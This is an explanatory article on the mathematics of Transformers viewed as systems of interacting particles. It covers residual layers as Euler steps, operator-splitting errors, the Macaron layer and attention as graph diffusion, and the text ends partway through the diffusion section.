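# Transformers as systems of interacting particles: attention as diffusion and feed-forward layers as convection

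## Tokens, layers and differential equations: what the reader needs first

A Transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and updates these vectors as they pass through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models descend from it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View* that the arithmetic of a Transformer layer has the same form as one step of a standard numerical method for computing how particles move. In this comparison, each vector is the position of a particle, and each layer moves all the particles. It connects the design of language models to the numerical analysis of differential equations.

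### What a Transformer layer computes

A program first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and looks up a learned vector for each one. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) gives the sizes for the open model Llama 3 70B: a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 8,192 numbers in each vector. The lookup ignores a token's position, so Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector that encodes it. The sum is the token's starting vector. Each layer then produces a new vector of the same size for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer.

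A layer has two sub-layers. The first is attention, where tokens exchange information. Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the vectors of the $n$ tokens. Three learned matrices turn each vector into a query $Qx_i$, a key $Kx_i$ and a value $Vx_i$. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key is a score for how much $j$ should count in the update of $i$. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

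$$\text{Att}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,Vx_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\big(\langle Qx_i,Kx_j\rangle/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n}\exp\!\big(\langle Qx_i,Kx_m\rangle/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a range where its gradients are nearly zero, which slows training. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ counteracts this.

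Suppose that in the phrase "the lazy dog", the query of "dog" scores 0 against "the", 2 against "lazy" and 1 against itself. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Attention's output for "dog" is 9% of the value of "the", 67% of the value of "lazy" and 24% of its own. In practice, a layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and one more matrix combines their outputs. The original model had eight heads of 64 dimensions each.

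The second sub-layer is a small feed-forward network:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=W_2\,\max(0,\;W_1x+b_1)+b_2$$

In the original model, this function expands a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and maps the result back to 512. Many newer models use a gated function instead of simply setting negative numbers to zero, as Serret notes. Each layer has its own weights and applies them to every token separately, without using any other token's vector. The particle view relies on this difference between the feed-forward and attention layers. Rigollet (2026) describes it the same way in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*: tokens interact in the attention layer but not in the feed-forward one.

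Neither sub-layer replaces the vector it receives. Its output is an addition:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i+\text{Att}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n),\qquad x_i^{\text{new}}=\tilde{x}_i+\text{FFN}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

This rule is the residual connection, which came from image networks. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) defined a building block as $y=F(x)+x$, where $F$ is the part with learned weights. The particle view depends on this addition because it makes a sub-layer's output a displacement from the token's current position.

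Two further parts complicate the picture. Layer normalization rescales each token's vector on its own: it subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\text{LN}(x)=g\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+b,$$

where $g$ and $b$ are learned, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Before $g$ and $b$ act, every vector of $d$ entries has a length of almost exactly $\sqrt{d}$, which is why mathematicians often idealize normalization as a rule that keeps tokens on a sphere. Vaswani and colleagues normalized after each addition. Many later models, GPT and LLaMA among them, normalize the input of each sub-layer instead, so that the running sum itself stays as it is. The later arrangement, $x+\text{Sublayer}(\text{LN}(x))$, is pure displacement. The original one moves the token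 and then rescales it.

The other part is the causal mask. A model that writes text one token at a time cannot use tokens that do not exist yet, so it sets $\alpha_{ij}=0$ whenever $j$ comes after $i$. The first token then attends only to itself, and influence runs only from earlier tokens to later ones.

### A rule for velocity, and Euler's method

An ordinary differential equation gives the velocity of a moving point at every place and time:

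$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x,t),\qquad x(0)=x_0$$

Given the starting point, the equation fixes the whole path, but for most functions $f$ nobody can write that path down as a formula. Euler's method approximates it. Compute the velocity at the present position, move in a straight line at that velocity for a short time $\gamma$, and repeat:

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+\gamma f(x_l,t_l)$$

Consider a point on a line that starts at 1 and always moves toward 0 at a speed equal to its distance from 0, so that $f(x)=-x$. With a step size of $\gamma=0.5$ the first velocity is $-1$, and the point moves to $1-0.5=0.5$. There the velocity is $-0.5$, and the second step ends at 0.25. The true position at time 1 is $e^{-1}\approx 0.368$. Smaller steps come closer:

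| Step size γ | Steps to reach time 1 | Euler's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.118 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.316 | 0.051 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.349 | 0.019 |

As the step size shrinks, the error of a single step, called the local truncation error, shrinks faster than the final error. One step of 0.5 misses the true path by 0.107, and one step of 0.25 misses it by 0.029, roughly a quarter as much. Halving the step size also doubles the number of steps, so the final error falls only by about half. If the steps are very large, the error can grow with each one. With $\gamma=3$, the same rule moves the point from 1 to $-2$, then to 4, then to $-8$, although the true path settles at 0.

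### Residual networks as Euler steps

An Euler step and a residual connection have the same form. If $F$ is the learned part of a residual block, setting $\gamma f(x_l,t_l)=F(x_l)$ turns $x_{l+1}=x_l+\gamma f(x_l,t_l)$ into $y=x+F(x)$. The layer number corresponds to time, and $f$ depends on $t$ because each layer has its own weights.

Several groups worked this out for image networks before anyone applied it to Transformers. E (2017), in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, wrote the deep residual network as the simplest discretization of a differential equation. He used this to explain the experimental finding that very deep networks train most easily when the input passes through the shortcut unchanged. For signals to neither explode nor vanish over hundreds of layers, each layer must change its input only slightly, as a small Euler step does.

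Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, put an explicit step size into the residual formula and asked when the forward pass is stable. Their smallest example has ten identical layers, a step size of 0.1 and three inputs of two numbers each. They varied only the weight matrix. The first matrix pushed the inputs apart and sent two that started close together in opposite directions. The second pulled all the inputs toward the origin, which erases the differences that a classifier needs. The third rotated them and preserved the distances between them. A deep network's behaviour can therefore follow from the kind of motion its weights produce, and the theory of differential equations has long had tools for classifying such motions.

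In *Beyond Finite Layer Neural Networks*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2017) credited E with first observing the link and extended it to other designs. They matched PolyNet, an image network with more elaborate blocks, to an approximation of the backward Euler method, which uses the velocity at the end of a step. They interpreted FractalNet as a Runge–Kutta scheme, which combines several velocity estimates per step. They also built a network from a numerical method that uses the two previous positions. On the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, their 56-layer version had an error of 6.31%, compared with 6.37% for an ordinary 110-layer residual network.

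Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, dropped the layers. A neural network supplies the velocity, and a standard solver sets the number of steps. On handwritten digits, this model had an error rate of 0.42% with 0.22 million parameters, compared with 0.41% for a residual network with 0.60 million. So a network with continuous depth can perform about as well as a layered one, at least on an easy task. This does not show that an ordinary residual network, trained in the usual way, behaves like a continuous system.

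Every residual network, trained or untrained, fits Euler's formula for any step size, because one can always define $f$ as $F/\gamma$. The algebra alone therefore cannot establish that a real network approximates a differential equation. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) obtains the equation by letting the number of layers $L$ go to infinity while the step size $T/L$ goes to zero, and describes the convergence as formal. A real network has a fixed number of layers. Its hidden states trace something like a smooth path only if each layer's displacement is small and neighbouring layers do similar things, which has to be checked by measurement. E remarked that the aim of a network is to represent data, so accuracy in approximating the differential equation was "not our primary concern". Anyone who argues that a more accurate numerical scheme should make a better network needs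 to address this point.

### Why a sentence needs many particles

In all of this work, each input is one particle. An image of fixed size becomes a single vector, which the network moves through a space with a fixed number of dimensions. Haber and Ruthotto's three inputs lay in the same plane, but none affected the path of another.

In their 2019 paper, Lu and colleagues gave two reasons why the single-particle picture does not carry over to language. The first is that sentences vary in length. At 512 numbers per token, a five-token sentence takes 2,560 numbers and a six-token sentence takes 3,072. Each sentence could still be treated as a single point, but sentences of different lengths would be points in different spaces, while the model applies the same weights to all of them. The second reason is that a Transformer layer contains two very different operations, one that draws on all the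 tokens and one that treats each token separately. A single velocity for a single particle does not capture that difference.

The solution is to treat each token as a particle. In the lecture slides *Dynamic System View of Deep Learning*, Lu compares the words of a document to the particles of an n-body system, the kind of model astronomers use for stars that attract one another. All tokens then move in the same space regardless of sentence length, and a longer sentence has more particles. Each particle's velocity is more complicated, however, because one part depends on the other particles and another part does not.

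### Convection and diffusion in physics

Lu and colleagues named these two parts after processes that physicists usually describe with a concentration. Pour dye into a stream. The current carries the patch of dye downstream, and this transport by the bulk motion of the water is convection (many authors call it advection). Meanwhile the patch widens and its centre grows paler, as dye passes from where there is much of it to where there is little. That is diffusion. If $c(s,t)$ is the concentration at distance $s$ along the stream at time $t$, the convection–diffusion equation with a constant current $v$ and a constant diffusion coefficient $D$ reads

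$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t}=-\,v\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial s}+D\,\frac{\partial^2 c}{\partial s^2}$$

The first term on the right moves the whole profile downstream at speed $v$ without changing its shape. The second term, which vanishes when $D=0$, lowers the concentration where it is above the average of its immediate surroundings and raises it where it is below, so peaks flatten and gaps fill. If $v=0$, the patch spreads around the place where it was poured.

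Hydrologists measure both effects at once. In the spring of 1990 the US Geological Survey injected a tracer dye into a stream at two levels of flow. At medium flow the water moved at an average of 0.23 foot (7 centimetres) per second, and the dye took about 18 hours to pass the downstream site. At low flow the water moved at 0.07 foot per second, and the dye took about 64 hours. Multiplying speed by duration gives a plume roughly 15,000 feet long in the first case and 16,000 in the second, so the slower current mostly explains the longer passage. In a real stream $D$ mainly represents eddies and differences in speed across the channel, since random molecular motion is far too slow to spread dye over miles.

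Lu and colleagues use "convection" and "diffusion" more loosely, and apply them to the particles themselves. Convection is the part of a particle's movement that doesn't depend on the other particles, and diffusion is the part that does. The feed-forward sub-layer therefore counts as convection and attention as diffusion.

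## How Lu and colleagues derive a Transformer layer from a particle equation

Lu and colleagues begin with $n$ particles in a space of $d$ dimensions. The velocity of particle $i$ is the sum of an interaction term $F$ (their diffusion) and a single-particle term $G$ (their convection):

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=F\big(x_i,[x_1,\dots,x_n],t\big)+G(x_i,t),\qquad x_i(t_0)=w_i$$

Every particle obeys the same $F$ and $G$, and particles differ only in their starting positions $w_i$.

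Euler's method could handle the whole velocity at once, by adding $\gamma(F+G)$ to each position. Lu and his co-authors use a splitting scheme instead. The attraction of such schemes, as Blanes, Casas and Murua (2024), in *Splitting methods for differential equations*, explain, is that the separate parts of an equation are often easier to solve than their sum, and many have an exact solution in closed form. The simplest is the Lie–Trotter scheme. It moves the particles under $F$ alone for a time $\gamma$. Then it sets the clock back to the start of the interval, leaves the particles where they are, and moves them under $G$ alone for the same time $\gamma$. The clock advances by $\gamma$ in total, because each part of the velocity has acted for exactly that long. With Euler's method for each of the two motions, one step reads

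$$\tilde{x}_i=x_i+\gamma F\big(x_i,[x_1,\dots,x_n],t\big),\qquad x_i(t+\gamma)=\tilde{x}_i+\gamma G(\tilde{x}_i,t)$$

Layer $l$ of a Transformer computes

$$\tilde{x}_{l,i}=x_{l,i}+\text{Att}^{\,l}_i(x_{l,1},\dots,x_{l,n}),\qquad x_{l+1,i}=\tilde{x}_{l,i}+\text{FFN}^{\,l}(\tilde{x}_{l,i})$$

The two pairs of formulas are the same if $\gamma F$ is the output of attention and $\gamma G$ is the output of the feed-forward sub-layer. With $F$ and $G$ defined this way, a Transformer solves the particle equation numerically, using the Lie–Trotter scheme and Euler's method with time step $\gamma$ (Claim 1 of the paper).

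| Particle equation | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Particle $i$ | Token $i$ |
| Starting position $w_i$ | The token's starting vector, including its position encoding |
| Time $t_l=t_0+\gamma l$ | Layer number $l$ |
| Position $x_i(t_l)$ | Hidden state of token $i$ on entering layer $l$ |
| $\gamma F$ at time $t_l$ | Output of layer $l$'s attention, all heads combined |
| Intermediate position $\tilde{x}_i$ | The token's vector between the two sub-layers |
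| $\gamma G$ at time $t_l$ | Output of layer $l$'s feed-forward sub-layer |

The claim dates from a June 2019 preprint. Its joint first authors, Yiping Lu and Zhuohan Li, did the work as interns at Microsoft Research Asia. That December, Lu and colleagues presented a shorter version at a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning and the physical sciences in Vancouver. The shorter version keeps the derivation but drops the numbered claim, and its diagram labels the sub-layers "diffusion step" and "convection step". Lu and colleagues presented the work again in 2020 at the DeepDiffEq workshop at ICLR.

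### What is exact and what is chosen

Claim 1 holds exactly because $F$ and $G$ are defined as whatever the sub-layers compute, divided by $\gamma$, and are not derived from a physical law. Any residual network fits Euler's formula for the same reason.

The value of $\gamma$ is therefore arbitrary. In the six-layer encoder of the original Transformer, the tokens travel for six units of time if $\gamma=1$, or for one unit at six times the speed if $\gamma=1/6$. The hidden states are the same either way, because the weights determine only the products $\gamma F$ and $\gamma G$. In *A Mathematical Explanation of Transformers*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2025) set the step to 1 and note that this amounts to a change in the network's parameters. Since a trained model doesn't determine its step size, a "small step" can only mean that a layer moves a token a short distance relative to something else,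 such as the length of the token's vector.

The weights also fix $F$ and $G$ only at the times that correspond to layers. A six-layer model gives each function at six times, but a differential equation needs their values at all times in between. Liang (2026), in *The Geometry of Semantic Space*, connects the weights of successive layers with a smooth cubic curve. Such a curve exists for any list of weights, even if neighbouring layers have nothing in common. Many other curves pass through the same points, and each gives a different differential equation with a different exact solution.

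Nor does the equation determine the architecture. Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026), in *YuriiFormer*, write down the same sum of an attention term and a feed-forward term and apply plain Euler to it. Both sub-layers then receive the same input:

$$x_i^{\text{new}}=x_i+\text{Att}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)+\text{FFN}(x_i)$$

This is the parallel layer of Google's language model PaLM. The Lie–Trotter scheme gives the more common sequential layer. Tai and colleagues say they chose sequential splitting partly because parallel splitting does not directly recover the standard Transformer. Numerical analysis can describe either design, but it does not by itself explain why most designers chose the sequential one.

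$F$ represents the attention sub-layer and $G$ the feed-forward sub-layer, so they only roughly separate interaction between particles from each particle's independent motion. Attention's weighted average includes the token's own value, and in a text-generating model the first token's attention output is just $Vx_1$, which involves no other particle. The causal mask also makes the interaction depend on a token's position in the sequence, whereas the equation as written uses the same $F$ for every particle.

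Lu and colleagues address layer normalization in a footnote, remarking that networks can do without it and that the correspondence still holds when it is present. The second remark is easy to verify for models that normalize the input of each sub-layer, because $\gamma F$ is then attention applied to normalized vectors. The original Transformer normalizes after the addition, so one has to define $\gamma F$ as the whole change, $\text{LN}(x_i+\text{Att}_i)-x_i$. The formula still looks like an Euler step, but the "velocity" now includes a rescaling that does not come from interactions between tokens.

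Tai and colleagues instead represent normalization with a third term in their equation, which holds each token's vector to a prescribed mean and variance. The matching sub-step projects the vector to the nearest one that meets this constraint. One layer then consists of six sub-steps: attention, normalization, the two linear maps of the feed-forward network, an average and another normalization. The average replaces the second residual connection. It gives half the sum that a Transformer computes, and the normalization that follows removes the factor of two. This describes the original layer more fully than a footnote does. The match is less exact than they claim, though, because the inner vector of their feed-forward network is the same size as the input, while the original's is four times as large.

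### Why doing one part after the other causes an error

An example with two one-dimensional tokens, at 1 and 3, shows what splitting does. Attention pulls each token toward their mean with velocity $F_i=\bar{x}-x_i$, the feed-forward step pushes each token upward with velocity $G(x_i)=x_i^2/10$, and the step size is $\gamma=0.5$. With attention first, the mean is 2, the velocities are 1 and −1, and the tokens move to 1.5 and 2.5. The feed-forward step then adds $0.5\times0.225$ and $0.5\times0.625$, so the layer's output is (1.613, 2.813). In the reverse order, the feed-forward step moves the tokens to 1.05 and 3.45. Their mean is now 2.25, and attention halves each token's distance from it, giving (1.650, 2.850).

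The results differ because averaging two numbers and then squaring is not the same as squaring them and then averaging. To see how large the difference is in general, write $X$ for the positions of all the tokens together, and let $F$ and $G$ stand for the velocities of all the tokens at $X$. Write $F'G$ for the rate at which $F$ changes while the tokens move with velocity $G$, and likewise for the other combinations. Suppose for now that $F$ and $G$ do not depend on time. The true velocity is $F+G$, so the acceleration is $(F+G)'(F+G)$, and the exact position after a time $\gamma$ is

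$$X+\gamma(F+G)+\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\big(F'F+F'G+G'F+G'G\big)+O(\gamma^3)$$

where $O(\gamma^3)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $\gamma^3$. If the Lie–Trotter scheme solves each of its two parts exactly, it arrives at

$$X+\gamma(F+G)+\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\big(F'F+2\,G'F+G'G\big)+O(\gamma^3)$$

Here $G$ acts on tokens that $F$ has already moved the whole way, while $F$ acts on tokens that $G$ has not yet moved at all. In the true motion both act at once. Subtracting the two expressions gives the splitting error:

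$$\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\big(F'G-G'F\big)+O(\gamma^3)$$

The expression in brackets is the commutator of $F$ and $G$. It is zero everywhere only if the order of the two motions makes no difference. In the example it is 0.2 for both tokens, one tenth of the mean squared distance from a token to all the tokens, itself included. It would be zero if the tokens coincided or if $G$ were linear.

Ladics (2010), in *Application of Operator Splitting to Solve Reaction–Diffusion Equations*, found a similar condition for chemicals that spread and react. Splitting is free of error for every distribution of the chemicals only if the reaction rates are polynomials of degree at most one. Feed-forward sub-layers and the softmax in attention are both nonlinear, so we should expect a splitting error in a Transformer.

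### The Strang–Marchuk scheme and the Macaron layer

Swapping $F$ and $G$ reverses the sign of the commutator, and a symmetrical arrangement can therefore cancel it. The Strang–Marchuk scheme moves the particles under $G$ for half a step, under $F$ for a full step, and under $G$ for another half step. Lu and colleagues write it with Euler sub-steps:

$$\tilde{x}_i=x_i+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}G(x_i,t)$$
$$\hat{x}_i=\tilde{x}_i+\gamma F\big(\tilde{x}_i,[\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_n],t\big)$$
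$$x_i(t+\gamma)=\hat{x}_i+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}G\big(\hat{x}_i,t+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\big)$$

Lu and colleagues prove the gain in accuracy in their appendix by cutting the middle step in two as well. This gives two Lie–Trotter steps of length $\gamma/2$ in opposite orders, $G$ before $F$ and then $F$ before $G$. Their leading errors are $\gamma^2/8$ times the commutator, with opposite signs, so they cancel. This leaves a local truncation error of third order, $O(\gamma^3)$, compared with second order for Lie–Trotter. Halving a small step should cut a third-order error to an eighth and a second-order error to a quarter.

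With $\gamma F$ and $\gamma G$ replaced by sub-layers, the scheme becomes a new kind of layer:

$$\tilde{x}_i=x_i+\tfrac12\text{FFN}^{\text{down}}(x_i)$$
$$\hat{x}_i=\tilde{x}_i+\text{Att}_i(\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_n)$$
$$x_i^{\text{new}}=\hat{x}_i+\tfrac12\text{FFN}^{\text{up}}(\hat{x}_i)$$

Lu and colleagues named their layer the Macaron layer, after the biscuit with a filling between two shells. To keep the same number of parameters as a standard layer, they made the inner width of each feed-forward network twice the width of the hidden state, instead of the standard four times. Their translation models also have a decoder, which writes the output sentence. It has an extra attention sub-layer, between self-attention and the closing feed-forward network, that reads the source sentence. The particle equation has no separate term for this sub-layer. In their tests of translation and language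 understanding, Macaron models scored higher than standard ones.

The Macaron layer is less constrained than the Strang–Marchuk scheme it is based on. The scheme uses the same function $G$ in both half steps, apart from the small change between times $t$ and $t+\gamma/2$, but the layer's two feed-forward networks have separate weights, which can become quite different in training. The factor of ½ doesn't constrain the trained model either, since doubling the output weights and bias of a feed-forward network cancels it.

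### The third-order error assumes exact sub-steps

The theorem in the appendix concerns exact flows: each sub-step must follow the true path under $F$ alone or under $G$ alone. A Transformer sub-layer takes one straight Euler step, and so do the formulas from which the Macaron layer comes. Ladics distinguishes the splitting error, which comes from handling the parts in turn, from the numerical error, which comes from solving each part approximately. Strang–Marchuk is a remedy for the splitting error. To find out what happens to the total, one can repeat the expansion with Euler sub-steps, leaving out terms of third order. The opening half step leads to

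$$X+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}G$$

Attention then computes its velocity at this new position:

$$X+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}G+\gamma F+\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}F'G$$

The closing half step computes $G$ at a position displaced by $\gamma F+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}G$:

$$X+\gamma(F+G)+\gamma^2\Big(\tfrac12F'G+\tfrac12G'F+\tfrac14G'G\Big)$$

Subtracting this from the exact solution leaves

$$\text{Strang–Marchuk with Euler:}\quad \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\Big(F'F+\tfrac12\,G'G\Big)+O(\gamma^3)$$

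The same calculation for the standard layer gives

$$\text{Lie–Trotter with Euler:}\quad \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\Big(F'F+G'G+F'G-G'F\Big)+O(\gamma^3)$$

The commutator is gone and $G'G$ is half as large, but $F'F$ is unchanged, so the error is still of second order. $F'F$ describes how the velocity that attention gives the tokens changes as they move. In the example, the tokens should slow down as they approach their mean, but an Euler step moves them at their initial speed throughout. No arrangement of feed-forward networks around a single attention step can correct this, because the correction requires evaluating $F$ again after attention has moved the tokens.

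A method has order $p$ if its local error shrinks like $\gamma^{p+1}$. Dujardin and Lafitte (2014) proved in *Asymptotic behavior of splitting schemes involving time-subcycling techniques* that a splitting method combined with approximate solvers has at least the lowest of the orders involved. Euler's method has order one, so this result guarantees only order one for the Macaron layer. The expansion shows that the layer has no higher order unless the leftover terms cancel.

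Each part of the example also has an exact solution. Under $F$ alone, the mean stays fixed and each token's distance from it is multiplied by $e^{-\gamma}$. Under $G$ alone, a token at $x$ moves to $x/(1-\gamma x/10)$. The table compares these exact sub-steps with Euler sub-steps. Its last two columns give the straight-line distance between the computed pair of positions and the true pair after one step.

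| Method | Result for γ = 0.5 | Error, γ = 0.5 | Error, γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True solution | (1.514, 3.015) | 0 | 0 |
| Lie–Trotter, Euler sub-steps (standard layer) | (1.613, 2.813) | 0.225 | 0.058 |
| Strang–Marchuk, Euler sub-steps (Macaron) | (1.637, 2.854) | 0.203 | 0.050 |
| Euler without splitting (parallel layer) | (1.550, 2.950) | 0.074 | 0.020 |
| Lie–Trotter, exact sub-steps | (1.498, 2.997) | 0.025 | 0.007 |
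| Strang–Marchuk, exact sub-steps | (1.517, 3.019) | 0.0045 | 0.0006 |

With exact sub-steps, Strang–Marchuk is more than five times as accurate as Lie–Trotter at $\gamma=0.5$, and halving the step cuts its error to roughly an eighth, as the theorem predicts. With Euler sub-steps, the advantage shrinks to about a tenth, and halving the step cuts the error only to a quarter, as it does for Lie–Trotter. This small advantage is also uneven, because the Macaron arrangement moves the upper token closer to its true position but the lower one further from its own.

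The parallel layer, which does no splitting, is the most accurate of the three Euler versions in this example. If accuracy in solving the particle equation were the right way to choose an architecture, this result would support PaLM's parallel design over the other two. Other choices of $F$ and $G$ would rank the three differently.

In a real model, $F$ and $G$ also change from layer to layer. Liang's expansion of the standard layer accounts for this by adding the rates at which the two functions change with depth to the terms in the bracket. The error then has three sources: the weights change during the step, the path under each part bends, and the two parts do not commute. Liang also points out that the neglected terms are not reliably small, because a step size of 1 is too large given how steeply a Transformer's velocities can vary. The expansion therefore identifies the sources of the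 error but does not strictly bound its size.

The equation that the Macaron layer is supposed to solve more accurately is not fixed. When an astronomer computes orbits, the law of gravity stays the same, so a better numerical scheme comes closer to the orbits it implies. Changing a network's layer and training again produces a new $F$ and a new $G$, and nobody needs the exact solution of either the old equation or the new one. Lu and colleagues expected that layers "more accurate from the ODE's perspective" would also perform better, but better test scores could not show that numerical accuracy was responsible.

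### In a stack, the half steps merge

So far the comparison has been between single layers. In a stack, each Strang–Marchuk step ends with the operation that begins the next. Write $G_{1/2}$ for a half step under $G$. Three steps, in the order in which they act, are

$$G_{1/2}\;F\;G_{1/2}\quad G_{1/2}\;F\;G_{1/2}\quad G_{1/2}\;F\;G_{1/2}$$

If the sub-steps are exact and $G$ does not change with time, two half steps in a row are the same as one full step, and the sequence becomes

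$$G_{1/2}\;F\;G\;F\;G\;F\;G_{1/2}$$

Three Lie–Trotter steps are $F\,G\,F\,G\,F\,G$. The Strang–Marchuk sequence differs only in that half a step of $G$ has moved from the end to the beginning. Programmers merge neighbouring half steps of $G$ to save work. Blanes and colleagues state more generally that any number of Strang–Marchuk steps equals the same number of Lie–Trotter steps, with one transformation before the first step and its inverse after the last. All of the gain in accuracy comes from these two adjustments.

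A Transformer already has learned components at both ends. Before the first attention sub-layer, a token's vector depends only on the token and its position in the sequence. An opening half step of feed-forward computation therefore turns each token-position pair into another fixed vector, which a large enough lookup table could store. After the last layer, a learned map turns the final hidden states into scores for possible next tokens, and training can adapt this map to whatever vectors it receives.

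The merger is only approximate in an actual Macaron network, because the neighbouring feed-forward networks have separate weights and take Euler steps. If both received the same input $x$, together they would add $\tfrac12\text{FFN}_a(x)+\tfrac12\text{FFN}_b(x)$. One network of the standard width can compute this sum exactly by placing the two inner layers side by side and adding their outputs. But network $b$ receives the output of network $a$, not $x$. This changes the sum by a term of order $\gamma^2$ and passes the token through two nonlinear operations in sequence instead of one.

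A 12-layer Macaron model is thus close to a standard 12-layer model, except that it does some feed-forward computation before any attention and has an extra nonlinear operation between consecutive layers. Either difference might affect its performance, whether or not the theory of splitting errors applies.

### What the particle view predicts

Claim 1 by itself rules nothing out. To make predictions, we need the stronger assumption that, in a trained model, $F$ and $G$ behave like the velocity of a smoothly moving system and each layer reasonably approximates a short stretch of that motion.

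On that assumption, the order of the sub-layers matters, because attention and feed-forward layers do not commute. *Improving the stability and efficiency of high-order operator-splitting methods* (2025) reports that the order of the operators can greatly affect the stability and accuracy of a splitting method, and that the effect is often hard to predict. For the two sub-layers, the leading splitting error has the same size in both orders but the opposite sign, so the orders should give different results, but the theory does not show which is better. Liang's conclusion that putting attention before feed-forward is not an arbitrary engineering choice therefore goes further than the algebra supports.

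Swapping two neighbouring sub-layers changes the result by a term of order $\gamma^2$, while removing a sub-layer changes it by a term of order $\gamma$. If the steps are small, a swap in a trained model should therefore do much less damage than a removal. In the example, swapping the sub-layers shifts each token by less than 0.04, while removing attention shifts them by 0.56 and 0.64.

Hidden states should also change smoothly with depth, with each layer moving a token a short way relative to the length of its vector and in nearly the same direction as the layer before. If two models of different depth approximate the same motion over the same total time, their hidden states should pass through similar positions, with shorter steps in the deeper model. But a network need not behave this way, because mathematicians have since proved that a residual network can deviate from its differential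 equation.

If $F$ and $G$ change smoothly with time, the weights can be a smooth function of depth. *Redesigning the Transformer Architecture with Insights from Multi-particle Dynamical Systems* (2021) points out that Transformers instead use separate parameters for $F$ and $G$ in every layer. A formula could compute each layer's weights from its depth, and the particle view suggests that this need not reduce performance much.

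Testing whether layers change smoothly with depth requires either comparing what neighbouring layers do to the same vectors or training a model whose weights vary smoothly by construction and measuring its performance. Comparing the weights directly is a poor test, because shuffling a feed-forward network's 2,048 inner units, together with their weights, leaves its function unchanged but makes its weight matrices look unrelated to those of neighbouring layers.

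Finally, attention should move tokens collectively and feed-forward layers should move them individually. This is partly true by design, since only attention uses the vectors of other tokens. In the example, attention halves the gap between the tokens from 2 to 1 and leaves their mean at 2. The feed-forward step then moves each token according to its own position, and the gap widens to 1.2. The design doesn't determine what kind of collective motion attention produces. The tokens in the example approach each other only because $F$ points toward the mean. Zimin and colleagues note that a learned value matrix can make tokens attract each other, repel each other, or do some of both.

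## Whether attention is diffusion in the physicist's sense

Lu and colleagues use "diffusion" for any movement that one particle causes in another. That definition would include gravity, which pulls bodies together, whereas physicists reserve the word for spreading, like that of dye in still water. Whether attention spreads anything in this way depends on which part of the model corresponds to the dye.

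There are two ways to set up the comparison. If each token is treated as a fixed place, like a point on a metal rod, and its hidden state as a quantity at that place, like a temperature, then diffusion evens out the hidden states. In the particle view, the token is a moving particle and the hidden state is its position, so diffusion drives the tokens apart.

Smoothing in the first of these two senses is concentration in the second. Suppose three points on an insulated rod have temperatures of 0, 50 and 100 degrees. As heat flows, all three approach 50. If we plot the temperatures as dots on a number line, the dots move toward one another and end up in the same spot.

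### Heat flow on a graph

Chamberlain, Rowbottom and colleagues (2021), in *GRAND*, built a family of neural networks on the first sense. Their networks process graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, and keep a vector for every node. They start from Fourier's law, under which heat flows from hot to cold at a rate proportional to the temperature gradient. On a graph, the gradient along an edge is simply the difference between its two ends, so the equation for node $i$ is

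$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_j a_{ij}\,(x_j-x_i),\qquad \sum_j a_{ij}=1$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ come from an attention function, so the network learns how strongly each pair of nodes exchanges heat. With the nodes' vectors stacked as the rows of $x$, the equation becomes $dx/dt=(A-I)x$, where $A$ is the matrix of attention weights and $I$ is the identity matrix. An Euler step of size $\tau$ moves each node's vector a fraction $\tau$ of the way toward the weighted average of its neighbours' vectors.

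Under this equation, as with heat, no node ever becomes hotter than the hottest node was at the start, or colder than the coldest. The hottest node has no hotter neighbour to draw heat from. Chamberlain and colleagues prove this bound and show that Euler's method is stable for step sizes between 0 and 1. They also point out that an existing design, the graph attention network, has the same update rule if it has residual connections and no other nonlinear operation between layers.

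Without a causal mask, a text is a graph in which every token has an edge to every other. But a Transformer's attention differs from graph diffusion in two ways. It adds the weighted average itself to the token, whereas graph diffusion adds the difference between the average and the token. It also multiplies the tokens' vectors by a value matrix before averaging them.

### The smoothing term inside attention

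The first difference matters less than it seems. Take the value matrix to be the identity and let the attention step have size $\gamma$. Then

$$x+\gamma Ax=(1+\gamma)\,x+\gamma\,(A-I)\,x$$

The second term on the right is graph diffusion. The first enlarges every token by the same factor. Taking that factor outside gives

$$x+\gamma Ax=(1+\gamma)\Big[x+\tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}(A-I)\,x\Big]$$

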